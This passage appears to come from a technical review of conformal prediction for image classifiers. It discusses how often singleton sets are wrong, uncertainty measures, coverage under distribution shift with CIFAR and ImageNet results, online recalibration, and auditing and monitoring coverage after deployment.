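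Coverage is exactly 90% in both cases. Sets with a single label are no more reliable than other sets in the first case, but in the second they miss the true label only one-sixteenth as often.

The guarantee does limit how often singletons are wrong. Every wrong singleton is a miss, so at most 1,000 of the 8,000 singletons, or 12.5%, can be wrong. If singletons make up a share s of all sets, their maximum error rate is α/s, which rises as singletons become rarer. With 2,000 singletons, half could be wrong, and with 1,000 or fewer, all could be. The limit is therefore weakest on hard datasets, where a predictor returns few singletons.

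*Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (Solomon, Roquain and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect extra misses among small sets. A set that contains every label cannot miss, so all the misses fall on sets that exclude at least one label. If the 2,000 larger sets in the example each contained all ten CIFAR-10 labels, the singletons would have an error rate of 12.5%. A good classifier has the opposite effect, because it tends to be right when it gives one label a high probability. Finding out which effect is larger requires measuring the error rate of the small sets.

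Filling empty sets with the top label also changes the error rate among singletons. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, 300 of the 9,300 singletons were wrong, or 3.2%. Filling the 700 empty sets adds another 300 errors, so 600 of the resulting 10,000 singletons are wrong, or 6%.

Measuring the error rate of singletons requires only labelled images that were not used in training or calibration. If 1,000 such images yield 800 singletons and 20 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2.5%, with a standard error of about 0.55 percentage points. This estimate averages over all labels, and the singleton {cat} may be wrong much more often than {ship}, so the user should also check each label separately.

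### Why different uncertainties can have the same size

A CIFAR-10 classifier might return {cat, dog} for a blurred photograph of a cat, and a sharper photograph would show which label is right. It might return the same set for a clear photograph because it has not learned to tell cats from dogs, and more training images could help. It might also return {cat, dog} for a fox. CIFAR-10 has no label for foxes, so both labels are wrong, and neither a sharper photograph nor more training images of cats and dogs would fix that.

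Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if it comes from the model's limited knowledge, and aleatoric if it would remain even with a perfect model. The uncertainty about the blurred cat is mainly aleatoric and the uncertainty about the fox is epistemic, but both prediction sets contain two labels.

Set size also doesn't reflect how narrowly a label entered or missed the set. If a label needs a probability of at least 22% to be included, an image with 99% for cat gets the set {cat}, and so does an image with 79% for cat and 21% for dog. If these probabilities were accurate, the first set would be wrong 1% of the time and the second 21% of the time.

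Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Predictive Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction*, propose measures that keep some of this information. They start from the conformal p-value of each label:

p-value(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the score of y) / (n + 1).

A label is in the prediction set exactly when its p-value is greater than α. In the earlier example with nine calibration scores, cat has a score of 0.30. Four calibration scores are at least that high, so cat's p-value is (4 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.5. Dog has a p-value of 0.3, and the other eight labels have 0.1 each. At α = 0.2, the set is therefore {cat, dog}.

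The next step raises the largest p-value to 1, which has the same effect as filling empty sets with the top label. The p-values then become upper limits on probability. In this example, the probability of dog is at most 30%, and the same limit applies to any group of labels that includes dog but not cat. The other eight labels together have a probability of at most 10%. The probability distributions within these limits form a credal set, in which the probability of cat ranges from 70% to 100%.

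One measure of uncertainty is the widest such range for any group of labels. Chau and colleagues prove that it always equals the second-largest p-value, here 0.3. A revised version of their paper, *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, adds measures that use all the p-values. One of them, U₁, amounts to averaging the logarithm of the set size over every possible error rate α, then dividing by the logarithm of the number of classes. In the example, the set has ten labels for α below 0.1, two labels from 0.1 to 0.3 and one label above that, so

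U₁ = (0.1 × log 10 + 0.2 × log 2 + 0.7 × log 1) / log 10 = 0.16.

A picture with 49% for cat and 49% for dog would get the same set at α = 0.2. But dog would have a p-value of 0.4, which would raise U₁ to 0.19.

### Testing set size as a warning

Selective prediction tests whether a measure of uncertainty can identify likely mistakes. The system rejects the most uncertain images first and gives the top label for the rest. If the measure is useful, accuracy on the remaining images rises as the system rejects more. Chau and colleagues averaged this accuracy over rejection rates from 0% to 90%, using the networks and ten random splits described earlier. The table shows their results with the LAC score, after filling empty sets. The first row gives each network's accuracy, which rejecting images at random would not change on average.

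| Images ranked by | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 94.37% | 68.83% | 63.24% |
| Set size, 90% target | 94.58% | 86.08% | 84.29% |
| Set size, 95% target | 95.16% | 86.06% | 84.07% |
| Set size, 99% target | 98.86% | 84.46% | 83.35% |
| Second-largest p-value | 99.18% | 86.29% | 83.46% |
| U₁ | 99.11% | 87.31% | 85.14% |
| Probability of the top label | 99.11% | 87.28% | 85.30% |

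Set size is a useful warning on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Rejecting the images with the largest sets first gives higher average accuracy than rejecting images at random, by 17 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 21 on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10 with a 90% coverage target, set size is useless because every set has exactly one label once the empty sets are filled, so ranking images by set size is the same as ranking them at random.

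Leaving the empty sets in place lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 89.69%, below that of random rejection. This happened because a rule that treats smaller sets as more reliable ranks empty sets as the most reliable, although with LAC an empty set indicates an uncertain image. Any system that uses set size as a warning therefore needs a separate rule for empty sets.

U₁ improves on the best of the three set sizes by 0.25 points on CIFAR-10, 1.23 on CIFAR-100 and 0.85 on TinyImageNet. However, it has almost no advantage over the probability of the top label, which every classifier provides. The two are level on CIFAR-10, U₁ is better by 0.03 points on CIFAR-100, and the top probability is better by 0.16 points on TinyImageNet. The last two differences are smaller than the standard errors of the averages, which are about 0.3 and 0.45 points.

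With APS, RAPS and SAPS, the top probability outperformed every credal measure on all seven combinations of dataset and network. The February version of the paper made the new measures look better because its main results compared them only with set size. In that version, the better of the two new measures with APS beat the best set-size result by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 points on CIFAR-100.

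The credal measures brought clearer gains on other datasets, but their value also depended on the network. On ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet classifiers, U₁ with LAC reached 88.07% for a ResNetv2-50, compared with 86.88% for the top probability. For a ResNet-18 on the same images, the top probability was slightly better, at 79.39% against 79.12%.

The choice of score affects how informative set size is. At a 99% target on CIFAR-100, ranking by APS set size gave an average accuracy of 84.41%, while RAPS gave 73.95%, only five points better than random rejection. This is probably because the rank penalty in RAPS makes set sizes more alike at such a strict target. Choosing a score only because its sets are small on average may therefore make set size a much weaker warning.

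The best coverage target for this purpose also varies by dataset. A 99% target worked best on CIFAR-10 and worst on CIFAR-100. Very accurate networks need a strict target, as explained earlier, but with a weaker network, a strict target produces large sets for many images, including some that the network classifies correctly.

### Images from unknown classes

If an image belongs to none of the classifier's classes, no prediction set can contain its correct label, so coverage for such images is zero whatever the target. At best, the set is unusually large or empty, which can serve as a warning.

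A conformal predictor can return a small set for an image that belongs to none of its classes. A CIFAR-10 classifier has learned to tell automobiles from nine other classes, such as birds and frogs, and wheels are strong evidence for "automobile" among those options. Given a photograph of a bicycle, it might compute a logit of 7 for automobile, 2 for truck and 0 for each of the other eight labels. Softmax turns these into a probability of 98.6% for automobile, and a typical LAC threshold would produce the singleton {automobile}, because the method never compares "automobile" with "none of these".

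Chau and colleagues tested whether set size could separate CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images or Fashion-MNIST clothing images. They used a CIFAR-10 network with a 90% coverage target and filled the empty sets. They measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image ranks as more uncertain than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Set size had an AUROC of 50%, the same as chance.

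This happens for the same reason as in the rejection test. Once the empty sets are filled, pictures of cats, trousers and bicycles all get single-label sets. Keeping the empty sets would preserve some warning for images on which the network spreads its probability across labels, but not for the bicycle, because the network gives one label nearly all the probability.

### Adding the overall level of the logits

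An ordinary photograph of an automobile might have logits of 17 for automobile, 12 for truck and 10 for every other label. Each logit is ten higher than the bicycle's, so the probabilities are the same, and the scores computed from them differ only because of the random number u.

The energy used in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* does differ between the two images. In its simplest form, it is

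E(x) = −log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

An image's energy is close to minus its largest logit when that logit is well above the others. The bicycle has an energy of about −7 and the automobile about −17. Images with lower energy tend to resemble the training data more.

The method multiplies each nonconformity score by a weight:

w(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(−β · E(x))),

where β is a positive setting. For clearly negative energies and an ordinary value of β, the weight is close to −E(x), or about 7 for the bicycle and 17 for the automobile. All images share a threshold q for the weighted scores, so a label enters the set if its original score is at most q/w(x). The bicycle's effective threshold is therefore about 2.4 times the automobile's, which lets more labels in. The coverage proof still applies because calibration images and new images get the same treatment.

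Two CIFAR-100 images show the potential benefit. A ResNet-56 gave its top label a probability of 1.0 for the first image and 0.998 for the second. That label was correct for the first image, but the correct label for the second ranked only 27th. The images' energies were −32.49 and −14.08, so the weights would make the effective threshold about 2.3 times as high for the misclassified image as for the other.

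The table gives the ResNet-56's average set sizes, in each case first without and then with the energy weights. The unfamiliar images came from Places365, a collection of scene photographs.

| Score | CIFAR-100, 90% target | CIFAR-100, 95% target | Places365, 90% target | Places365, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS | 3.17 / 3.16 | 6.91 / 6.49 | 6.18 / 86.76 | 14.91 / 93.40 |
| RAPS | 3.13 / 3.13 | 8.17 / 6.18 | 3.70 / 5.53 | 8.95 / 9.05 |
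| SAPS | 2.87 / 2.87 | 7.47 / 5.94 | 3.78 / 5.55 | 8.82 / 9.53 |

On familiar images, the weights make no practical difference at a 90% target but help at stricter targets. At 99%, they reduced average set size from 25.79 to 22.90 labels for APS and from 30.88 to 23.63 for RAPS. They also helped more when the network was trained on an uneven version of CIFAR-100, in which some classes had fewer images than others. For that network, the average APS set shrank from 8.44 to 7.41 labels even at a 90% target.

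On Places365, APS with energy weights gives a very clear warning, because its average set contains 87 of the 100 labels. The sets are probably this large because APS scores never exceed 1, so every label enters once an image's effective threshold reaches 1. RAPS and SAPS keep their sets small by adding penalties for low-ranked labels. Without the weights, an average RAPS set has 3.70 labels for unfamiliar images and 3.13 for familiar ones, a difference too small to alert anyone who sees a single set. The weights raise the average for unfamiliar images to 5.53, which is better but still a weak signal.

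Many Places365 images could have received single-label sets without this showing in the average set size, and the paper does not report how many did. It proves that expected energy rises with the difficulty of an image for a well-trained classifier, but this holds only on average. An unfamiliar object that happens to produce a large logit will still get a small set. Places365 is also an imperfect test of unfamiliarity because some of its scenes contain castles, bridges and skyscrapers, which are CIFAR-100 classes.

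### Controlling errors among the selected sets

Selection-aware methods address singleton errors. The user defines which sets are informative enough to report, such as singletons or sets with at most three labels. The method controls the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of reported sets that miss the recorded label. If the method reports nothing, the share counts as zero. In the earlier example, 800 misses among 8,000 reported singletons would be a rate of 10%, regardless of how many misses occurred among the other sets.

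If only singletons count as informative, the procedure of Solomon and colleagues is simple. It reports the top label when its probability is above a cut-off t and otherwise abstains. For each possible t, it estimates the false coverage rate by dividing two shares:

estimated rate = [(1 + wrong calibration images above t) / (n + 1)] / [test images above t / m],

where n is the number of calibration images and m the number of test images. It then uses the smallest t for which the estimate is no higher than α.

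Suppose there are 500 calibration images, 500 test images and a limit of 10%. At a cut-off of t = 0.5, 60 calibration images have a wrong top label with a probability above the cut-off, and 480 test images have a top label above it. The estimated rate is 12.7%, which is over the limit. At t = 0.7, the counts fall to 39 and 430, and the estimate is 9.3%. The method can then report those 430 labels and abstain on the other 70 images, which might go to a person.

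For larger informative sets, the method, called OGInfoSP, chooses the set and decides whether to report it in one step. It gives each candidate set C a value:

value(C) = P(C)/|C| + μ · (P(C) − (1 − α)),

where P(C) is the classifier's estimated probability that C contains the correct label and |C| is its size. The first term rewards small sets and the second penalises sets whose estimated coverage is below the target. The calibration images determine μ, the weight of the second term. The method picks the set with the highest value and abstains if no value is positive.

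Suppose an image has three possible labels with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the limit α is 10%, and sets may have one or two labels. OGInfoSP returns only the top label when μ is below 1/3, returns the top two when μ is at least 1/3 but below 4, and abstains when μ is 4 or more. A stricter calibration result, meaning a higher μ, therefore produces first a larger set and then no set.

Solomon and colleagues prove that OGInfoSP keeps the false coverage rate at or below α with a finite number of images. The proof assumes that the data are drawn independently from one source and that no image's set loses labels as μ rises. The second condition holds for common rules such as a maximum set size. The guarantee covers all reported sets together, so if the user allows sets of up to three labels, the singletons among them can have an error rate above α. To control singleton errors, the user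 has to report only singletons.

The full guarantee also requires a batch of test images, because the estimate uses the number of test images above the cut-off. For images that arrive one at a time, a second version uses only the calibration images. Its finite-sample guarantee is weaker, because it only ensures that the probability of an image getting a reported set that is wrong is at most α. Standard conformal prediction already gives this kind of bound for singletons, and the bound allows the error rate among the reported sets to exceed α. The two versions performed almost identically in the experiments, and Solomon and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, both converge to the same optimal rule as the amount of data grows.

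The CIFAR-10 experiments used a small convolutional network, a false coverage rate limit of α = 10%, and 1,000 repetitions with 1,000 calibration and 500 test images each. Half of the calibration images were used to correct the network's probabilities. In one test, a prediction set counted as informative if it left out "cat". In another, it had to contain exactly one label, and that label had to be an animal. Reporting the top label whenever it was informative led to a false coverage rate far above 10% in both tests.

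Standard conformal prediction, followed by discarding the uninformative sets, stayed below the 10% limit when all ten classes were equally common. This result depended on the data, and no theorem guarantees it. With only birds, cats and dogs, the method also stayed below the limit when the classes were equally common. It exceeded the limit when cats made up 60% of the calibration and test images and a set had to exclude "cat" to count as informative.

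OGInfoSP also reported more useful sets than standard conformal prediction in the ten-class tests with equally frequent classes. Usefulness here is the share of test images with a correct reported set, with a two-label set counting half as much as a one-label set. OGInfoSP's lead was larger over InfoSP and InfoSCOP, two earlier selection-aware methods from 2025. InfoSP lowers the error rate allowed for each set in proportion to the share of images it selects. If it selects 200 of 500 images under a 10% error limit, it builds their sets with an error rate of 4%, which can be stricter than necessary.

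Without the correction to the probabilities, OGInfoSP produced essentially no useful output in the test with single animal labels. Poor probabilities do not invalidate the guarantee, but they can make the method abstain on nearly everything.

Selection-aware methods do not solve the problem of unknown classes, because their guarantee also assumes that test images come from the same source as the calibration images. Suppose a system reports 400 singletons for images of known classes and 20 are wrong, an error rate of 5%. If it also receives 50 photographs of bicycles and labels each one {automobile}, the error rate rises to 15.6% (70 of 450).

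## What happens when deployment images differ from calibration images

The coverage proof assumes that the score of a new image's recorded label is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. If the camera lens fogs over, the network gives correct labels lower probabilities and their scores rise, but the threshold stays the same because it depends only on the calibration images. In the earlier example with nine calibration scores and an 80% target, the two highest of the ten ranks are misses. If those ranks become twice as likely, coverage drops to 60%.

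The drop in coverage depends on how far the scores move and how many were already close to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.78 and fog raises no correct label's score by more than 0.1. Then only images that would have scored between 0.68 and 0.78 can lose coverage, so if they make up 4% of all images, coverage falls by at most four points. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) proves a general limit of this kind. The limit depends on how sharply the network responds and on how much the images change, which a user rarely knows.

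### Changes in conditions, class frequencies and time

Images can change when a camera is replaced, the weather changes or a daytime system is used at night. In the simplest case, called covariate shift, some kinds of picture become more common, but the label probabilities for any given picture stay the same. Fog or sensor noise can also change those probabilities, since a blurred shape that used to be a cat may now be equally likely to be a dog.

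Coverage can fall when class frequencies change, even if the images within each class look the same. For the CIFAR-10 predictor with 45% coverage for cats and 95% for the other classes, overall coverage falls from 90% to 65% if cats go from 10% to 60% of the images. Setting a separate threshold for each class prevents this, because 90% coverage in every class gives 90% coverage for any mixture of them. Separate thresholds don't help if the cats themselves start to look different.

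Either change can also happen gradually. A threshold recalibrated in June may suit July and fail in December, so gradual drift calls for repeated correction. (Deliberate tampering needs guarantees of its own, and no threshold can cover images from unknown classes.)

### The corrupted test sets

In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced a standard way to simulate changed conditions. CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and TinyImageNet-C apply 15 corruptions, such as Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and low contrast, to the original test images. Each corruption has five severity levels, so one test image yields 75 altered copies with the same label. Because the clean and corrupted versions show the same objects, a difference in coverage between them must come from the corruption.

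The corruptions are artificial, and each corrupted copy has only one. A real camera at night produces pictures that are dark, noisy and blurred at once, and the subjects also change. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 test a more natural change, with new photographs for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, collected to reproduce the original test set.

### How much coverage drops

Siahkali and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on clean CIFAR images and calibrated them to an 80% coverage target. They altered the test images with random changes in contrast and brightness, small displacements and Gaussian noise, all controlled by a strength σ. Recalibrating on labelled images altered in the same way restored coverage to about 80%, and the last column of the table shows the average set size after this recalibration.

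| Images in use | Coverage, old threshold | Set size, old threshold | Set size, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.3 | 75.9% | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.9 | 51.5% | 0.86 | 2.34 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.5 | 30.0% | 0.83 | 5.06 |
| CIFAR-100, σ = 0.3 | 75.4% | 4.52 | 5.76 |
| CIFAR-100, σ = 0.7 | 56.0% | 5.01 | 17.05 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 66.2% | 0.89 | 1.35 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 63.9% | 0.89 | 1.48 |

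The strongest CIFAR-10 setting is extreme, since its contrast factor can turn negative and invert the image. The results for CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are more worrying because coverage was 14 and 16 points below the target on uncorrupted photographs.

On CIFAR-10, the sets became slightly smaller as coverage fell from 76% to 30%, so someone who monitored only set size might have concluded that the network was becoming more certain.

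Kasa and Taylor had already found this pattern on ImageNet in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023). They calibrated six networks on clean images with a 90% coverage target and kept the thresholds fixed. The table compares results on clean images with results on motion-blurred images, the latter averaged over the five severity levels. ViT-B, a vision transformer, is more accurate than the ResNet-50.

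| Network and score | Clean: coverage / size | Motion blur: coverage / size |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, LAC | 89.9% / 2.05 | 52.8% / 3.10 |
| ResNet-50, RAPS | 89.9% / 3.78 | 54.3% / 4.54 |
| ResNet-50, APS | 89.9% / 9.06 | 86.4% / 117.77 |
| ViT-B, LAC | 90.0% / 1.19 | 71.8% / 1.16 |
| ViT-B, APS | 90.0% / 4.64 | 89.4% / 27.10 |

Blur spreads the classifier's probability over more labels, so fewer labels reach LAC's fixed cut-off, while APS needs a longer list to reach its threshold. The APS lists are too long to be very useful, but their length shows that something is wrong. The rank penalty in RAPS removes most of this protection.

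Even mild changes to the images affected LAC's coverage. With the ResNet-50, coverage was 80.8% at the lowest severity of the contrast corruption and 7.3% at the highest. On ImageNetV2, a new test set that closely imitates the original, LAC covered about 81% of images for all six networks.

### Weighting the calibration images

Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a repair for covariate shift in 2019. It gives each calibration image a weight equal to the density ratio

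w(x) = (density of x among the new images) / (density of x among the old images).

The threshold for a new image x is then the smallest q for which

(sum of w(x_i) over calibration images with scores of at most q) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary threshold.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration images show daytime scenes and 100 show night scenes. The prediction sets miss the true label for 8% of the day images and 28% of the night images, which gives 90% coverage overall. If half of the deployment images are taken at night, coverage falls to 82%. To correct for this, each calibration image is weighted by its group's share of deployment images divided by its share of calibration images. The weights are 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, for day images and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for night images. One night image then counts as much as nine day images, and the threshold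 rises until the weighted share of misses is back at 10%. The weighted threshold is less precise, because the 1,000 weighted images are only about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones.

The guarantee holds only if a given picture has the same label probabilities before and after the change, every kind of new image also occurs among the old ones, and the user knows the weights. In practice, the user has to estimate the weights, for example by training a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. This is difficult with 3,072 pixel values per image.

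Weighting clean CIFAR-10 calibration images cannot correct for severe corruption, because practically none of them contain heavy noise. With a 90% coverage target, if the new image's own weight exceeds a tenth of the total, the threshold becomes infinite and the prediction set contains every label. Siahkali and colleagues also point out that when the appearance of each class changes, label probabilities may change too, and weighting is then generally not enough to restore coverage.

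### Updating α after each miss

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès took another approach in 2021. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, makes no assumption about how the images change, but it needs the correct label after each prediction. It replaces the fixed error rate α with a working rate α_t and updates it after every image:

α_(t+1) = α_t + η · (α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the label and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size.

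With α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger. A covered label raises α_t by 0.001, so nine covered labels offset one miss. Twelve misses in a row would push α_t from 0.1 to below zero, and the sets would then contain every label.

Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, state the guarantee for a general version of the method. After T images, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

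(D + η) / (ηT),

where D is the largest value the adjusted quantity can need. For α_t, D is 1. With η = 0.01, the limit is 10.1 percentage points after 1,000 images and 1 point after 10,000.

The guarantee covers only the average over the whole period. Coverage of 98% in summer and 82% in winter would meet a 90% target if both seasons had the same number of images. Bhatnagar and colleagues therefore developed SAOCP, which runs many updating rules at once. Each rule starts at a different time, expires after a set number of images and gets more weight if it has recently done well. A simpler method in the same paper, SF-OGD, uses one rule whose steps shrink as past updates accumulate.

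The paper tests SAOCP and SF-OGD on TinyImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, a 90% coverage target and a score similar to RAPS. The corruption severity changed every 500 images, either jumping between clean and level 5 or rising one level at a time. Measured over windows of 100 images, coverage stayed closest to 90% with these two methods, especially after sudden changes. Almost all the adaptive methods produced sets of similar size. The paper presents these results as noisy curves. Even with a true coverage of 90%, measured coverage in a window of 100 images has a standard deviation of three percentage points.

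*Multi-model Ensemble Conformal Prediction in Dynamic Environments* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2024) gives average figures for the CIFAR datasets. Its method, SAMOCP, shifts weight between four networks according to their recent performance. The other methods in the table, including FACI, which combines several step sizes, use a single DenseNet-121. The target coverage is 90%, and severity changes after every 500 images.

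| Method | CIFAR-100-C, gradual: coverage / size | CIFAR-10-C, sudden: coverage / size |
|---|---|---|
| FACI | 89.6% / 5.77 | 89.6% / 1.30 |
| SF-OGD | 90.0% / 6.04 | 90.0% / 1.46 |
| SAOCP | 88.9% / 5.80 | 88.8% / 1.41 |
| SAMOCP | 88.2% / 5.43 | 88.4% / 1.24 |

All four methods have coverage within two points of the target, far closer than the fixed thresholds in the earlier experiments. SAMOCP has the smallest sets but also the lowest coverage, so part of its advantage comes from leaving out the true label more often. The averages mix clean and corrupted batches, so they don't show coverage at the highest severity.

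Online updating also depends on how accurate its labels are. In a CIFAR-100 experiment with a 90% target, *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) found that 15% wrong labels moved coverage 4.5 points off target and produced sets of 64 classes. Correcting for the noise reduced the error to 0.3 points and the sets to 44 classes, which is still too many for most purposes.

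### Adapting without labels

A system often has many new images but no labels for them. Siahkali and colleagues show why calibrating on the network's top labels, as if they were correct, fails in this case. Their score for a label is the largest logit among the other labels minus the label's own logit, so it is negative for the top label and positive for all others. A threshold computed only from top labels is also negative, so each prediction set contains either the top label or nothing. Coverage therefore cannot exceed the network's accuracy on the new images.

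Their alternative mixes in random labels where the network is unsure:

calibration label = top label if H(x) ≤ u, and a random label otherwise.

H(x) is the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many labels. Random labels usually have high scores, so they raise the threshold and enlarge the sets. The user picks the largest cut-off u that still meets the target on labelled images from the old source, then applies it to the new images.

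The table compares this source-tuned method with two others at an 80% target. ECP multiplies all probabilities by a factor that grows with the entropy of the new images, so more labels pass the old cut-off. WQLCP makes a similar adjustment using a separate network's error in reconstructing the images.

| Images in use | Top label taken as correct | Source-tuned | ECP | WQLCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
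| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.3 | 70.0% / 0.79 | 90.1% / 1.46 | 77.2% / 0.95 | 99.1% / 3.52 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.5 | 29.1% / 0.79 | 78.4% / 4.84 | 38.6% / 1.24 | 84.6% / 5.75 |
| CIFAR-100, σ = 0.7 | 26.4% / 0.81 | 86.1% / 24.56 | 84.2% / 20.47 | 95.3% / 46.12 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 62.5% / 0.80 | 91.8% / 2.32 | 71.3% / 1.01 | 97.9% / 3.80 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 60.5% / 0.81 | 87.9% / 2.14 | 68.3% / 0.99 | 96.3% / 3.73 |

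The source-tuned method does much better than keeping the old threshold, but its coverage ranges from 78% to 92% for the same 80% target. When there are many classes, its coverage can far exceed the target. On corrupted ImageNet images with a 90% target, its sets averaged 508 of the 1,000 labels and contained the true label for 99.2% of images. Recalibrating with labeled images gave sets averaging 145 labels.

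All these methods change only the threshold. Siahkali and colleagues confirm that at equal coverage, the source-tuned sets are almost the same size as those from recalibration with labels, because both use the same score. The difficulty is finding the right threshold without labels.

The theory gives only a weak guarantee of coverage on the new images. It assumes that class frequencies stay the same, and its lower bound on coverage depends on the network's errors on those images, which can't be measured without labels. For CIFAR-100 at σ = 0.3, the estimated bound was 36%, while measured coverage was about 93%.

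### Auditing the classifier with a few new labels

Recalibrating on a few hundred labelled images from the new source is enough to restore overall coverage, but the misses may still be concentrated among the images that changed most. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a second model, the audit, that learns to predict whether the original network's top label is correct.

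The method divides the newly labelled images in half. It trains the audit on one half, with each image marked by whether the original network classified it correctly, and uses the other half for calibration. In the experiments, the audit is a random forest of 300 decision trees. Its inputs include the network's top probability, the entropy and the distance to training images in the network's feature space. The audit can also work without the original training data, using only the network's outputs.

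Zhou and colleagues use the audit's estimate r(x) in three ways:

- **Corrected probabilities.** The top label gets probability r(x), and every other label k gets (1 − r(x)) · η_k(x). Here η_k(x) estimates how often k is the correct label when the network wrongly gives this top label. Ordinary calibration follows.
- **Two groups.** Images with r(x) up to 0.7 and images above 0.7 get separate thresholds.
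- **Overlapping groups.** The method requires 90% coverage on both sides of five cut-offs, from 0.5 to 0.9.

Suppose the network assigns "automobile" a probability of 98%, but the chance that this label is correct is 30% according to the audit. If half of the images the network mislabels as automobiles are trucks and 30% are ships, the corrected probabilities are 30% for automobile, 35% for truck and 21% for ship, and the prediction set grows from one label to several.

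The CIFAR experiment mixed 90% clean CIFAR-10 images with 10% from CIFAR-10-C, using the contrast corruption at its highest severity. The original network was a ResNet-18 trained on clean images. To identify hard images, Zhou and colleagues looked at the 50 most similar images in a separate labelled collection. An image counts as hard if the network was right on at most a third of them, and as easy if it was right on more than two thirds. These are averages over 30 runs with 2,000 newly labelled images and a 90% target, each given as coverage and set size:

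| Method | All images | Hard images | Easy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, recalibrated | 90.0% / 1.93 | 45.8% / 3.55 | 95.0% / 1.48 |
| Temperature scaling | 89.9% / 2.37 | 52.6% / 4.18 | 93.9% / 1.89 |
| New network | 90.0% / 5.59 | 81.0% / 6.70 | 91.7% / 5.41 |
| Audit, corrected probabilities | 90.0% / 3.53 | 88.8% / 8.28 | 89.5% / 2.45 |
| Audit, two groups | 90.2% / 2.71 | 70.4% / 6.19 | 91.8% / 1.82 |
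| Audit, overlapping groups | 90.1% / 2.70 | 80.3% / 7.33 | 90.8% / 1.70 |

All methods reach 90% coverage overall because they calibrate on the new mixture, but standard sets omit the correct label for more than half of the hard images. Corrected probabilities nearly close that gap, though the sets then contain more than eight of the ten labels. Choosing that many labels at random would cover 83% of images, so these sets are useful mainly as a signal that the network can't classify the image.

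With only 200 labelled images, sets built from corrected probabilities still covered 84.9% of the hard images, compared with 48.9% for standard sets. In a separate test with 500 labelled images, Zhou and colleagues raised the share of corrupted images to 40%. Standard sets' coverage of hard images then rose to 76.9%, because the extra corrupted images in the calibration set raised the threshold. Sets built from corrected probabilities covered 89.5%.

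The comparison with a new network is less informative than it looks because that network learned from only half of the newly labelled images, at most 1,000 here, and a user would more likely fine-tune the existing network. The CIFAR experiment also tested only one corruption, which was present in the labelled sample. If fog appears later, neither the audit nor the calibration set contains examples of it, and the guarantee no longer holds.

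Even without further change, the grouped versions guarantee 90% only for groups defined by the audit's own estimates. For groups defined by the network's true reliability, Zhou and colleagues prove that the guaranteed coverage falls by up to

(1 + α) · (share of images the audit puts in the wrong group) / (share of images in the group).

If the audit misplaces 2% of all images and the unreliable group makes up 10%, the guarantee falls by 22 points to 68%.

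### Monitoring coverage after deployment

A simple safeguard is to label a random sample of the images in use and count how many sets contain the correct label. With 500 labelled images and a true coverage of 90%, the standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 1.3 percentage points.

Observed coverage of 87% (435 of 500 images) is more than two standard errors below the 90% target. If true coverage were still 90%, a result this low would occur about 2% of the time, so it is worth investigating.

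Coverage of 87% or lower on a sample of 500 can occur without a shift, because a system calibrated on 1,000 images may have been slightly below 90% from the start. Accounting for this roughly doubles the probability of such a result without a shift, to about 4%. A team that runs this test every week on a system with exactly 90% coverage is more likely than not to get at least one false alarm within a year. The test can also miss a real drop. If coverage has fallen to 87%, a sample of 500 will show 87% or less only about half the time.

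A drop in coverage for a small group of images is easy to miss. If 5% of the images are dark and their coverage drops from 90% to 50%, overall coverage falls by just two points. Examining the 25 dark images in the sample separately would reveal the problem. The sample also has to be random, because if staff label only the images with large sets, they learn nothing about the singletons on which the system acts automatically.

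Before labels arrive, a user can detect changes in the images by tracking set sizes, the network's probabilities and image properties such as brightness, but these measurements don't show whether coverage has changed. In Kasa and Taylor's experiment, motion blur reduced the vision transformer's LAC coverage from 90% to 72%, while the average set size went from 1.19 to 1.16. If a system with that drop processes 10,000 images a day and labels take two weeks, about 25,000 more sets than expected will miss the correct label before the user can first check coverage.

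Some changes affect the correct labels but not the images. If the operator of a road camera decides to count pickup trucks as trucks instead of automobiles, the images, probabilities and prediction sets stay the same, and the operator can find out that the sets are wrong only by checking them against new labels.

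## Guarantees for maliciously altered images through added noise

An attacker can pick whichever small change to an image does the most damage. They can try to push the correct label out of the prediction set or make the set too large to be useful. Recalibrating on recent images, as one would for fog or a new camera, doesn't solve the problem because the next attack can differ from the last.

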